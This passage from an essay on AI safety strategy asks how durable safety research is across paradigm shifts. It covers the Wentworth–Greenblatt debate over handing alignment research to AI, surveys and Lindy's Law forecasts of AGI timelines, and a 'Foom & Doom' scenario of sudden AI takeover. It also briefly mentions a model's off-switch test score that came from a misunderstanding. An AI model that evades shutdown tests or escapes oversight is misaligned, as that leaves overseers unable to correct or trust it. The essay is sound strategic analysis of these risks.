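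The values of r and c are invented, and c may be higher than it looks, because checking that a repeated experiment still measures the same thing may take a lot of work even when repeating it takes little. Rerunning the gridworlds on language models in 2026 took little more than turning them into text, but somebody had to read one model's reasoning to find out that its excellent off-switch score came from a misunderstanding.

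Being able to repeat experiments cheaply also weakens the case for running some of them today. If an assistant can repeat an experiment on the next system for a tenth of the cost, it could probably have run the original just as cheaply a few years later. The early researcher contributes the choice of question, a design that others can copy, and results in time to be useful. Toby Ord's doubts about specific early research apply more to experiments that will be easy to do later than to deciding which experiments are worth doing.

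### Before or after AI does the research

All of this matters less if people hand safety research over to AI before the next shift. Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research debated this in 2025. Greenblatt pointed out that in many fields, such as medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, most progress comes from small improvements that combine easily. A paradigm shift can still invalidate earlier work, but he did not think it obvious that one would do so in AI safety before AI could replace human researchers.

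Wentworth thought that a shift was certain at some point before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the order of events should not decide the matter anyway. If humans hand the whole problem to AI, they risk getting what he calls slop, work that looks right to the person checking it but fails once the paradigm changes. To recognise slop, people would need to understand for themselves what carries over. Greenblatt answered that they could assess an AI's competence and judgement in other ways, much as they might with a team of human researchers, without checking whether each result would generalise. He guessed that careful use of current methods could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and could imagine being persuaded of a considerably lower figure.

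By the end, Greenblatt agreed that AIs doing vast amounts of research would probably produce new paradigms before wildly superhuman AI. Wentworth accepted that someone could deliberately stick with today's methods and scale them up, though he doubted that anyone would or that it would work. They still disagreed about whether people can trust AI with research whose quality they cannot check. In February 2026, people at a summit of AI safety leaders were still debating whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or "merely a hope", according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

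If Greenblatt is right, human research has to last only until the handover, so a high depreciation rate does less damage. If Wentworth is right, people will still need some knowledge that survives the shift so they can check the AI's work, which makes durable research more valuable than its share of the stock of research suggests.

### What the surveys found

Few surveys have asked safety researchers directly what the next shift will be. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 people held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews predate reasoning agents, so they now mainly show what people thought then. Seven interviewees said that the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Nobody from MIRI took part, and the interviewer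 warned against treating the counts as if they came from a proper sample.

Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on the current paradigm even if it was not the most likely route, because they could not study a future one. This is close to Christiano's argument. Daniel Filan, one of those who expected something different, recalled that many people had once expected AGI to look like AlphaGo. He guessed that AGI would relate to language models much as language models relate to AlphaGo.

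Some of their doubts now have partial answers. Adam Gleave wondered whether training on short tasks would let a system do long ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in April 2026 a model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to about an hour and a half. By early May, that limit had risen to just over three hours. Greenblatt expected that models might need to reason in something other than words, and some developers are now working on looped models that do this.

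AI researchers in general are more sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The 76% is not a forecast of a paradigm shift, because the question was only about scaling, and someone who expected language models to reach AGI with a new training method could have answered "unlikely".

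Researchers still disagree about the next shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the choice between scaling and new approaches "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasting AGI. *From AGI to ASI* treats topics that already have large research communities as developments of the current paradigm, and considers true shifts nearly impossible to predict.

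Astral Codex Ten gives a forecast anyway, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If the current state of affairs has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

t/(t + x).

A paradigm that has lasted t years then has a 25% chance of changing within the next t/3 years. Transformers are nine years old and modern deep learning is sixteen, so there is a 25% chance of a shift as large as transformers within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five.

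The same formula gives the chance of a shift before AGI. In a February 2026 survey of 59 safety leaders, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, surveyed in April and May with a different definition of AGI, gave a median of 2050.

| Size of shift | Last one | Chance of another by 2033 | Chance of another by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
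| Reasoning agents | 2024 | 78% | 92% |
| Transformers | 2017 | 44% | 73% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 30% | 60% |

If AGI arrives when the safety leaders expect, the chance of a large shift before then is close to even. That doesn't support Wentworth's confidence or a plan that ignores his view. The safety leaders are a selected group, and one commenter estimated that they do perhaps 30% of the serious thinking about existential risk. The formula is also crude because it uses only one past date. Astral Codex Ten expects shifts to come sooner than the formula implies, because there are more researchers and AI will help them. But it also says that leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, which would delay a shift.

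### How much warning there would be

How much safety research becomes obsolete also depends on how quickly a new paradigm takes over, because researchers need time with a new system to adapt their methods. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up. Companies already have the computing power, so the next paradigm could reach full scale much sooner, as reasoning agents did.

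*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on sudden AI takeover, describes a worse case. Its author expects dangerous AI to arrive, probably in 5 to 25 years, through a simple method that nobody has discovered yet, and to become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone deploys it. Safety researchers would have no weaker version to practise on, so it wouldn't help that they could easily rerun their experiments.

A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* thought this unlikely. A new method would probably work poorly at first, people would combine it with language models, and it would take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the range of human ability. Reinforcement learning returned this way, which gave some researchers time to prepare new safety benchmarks before reasoning agents became dominant.
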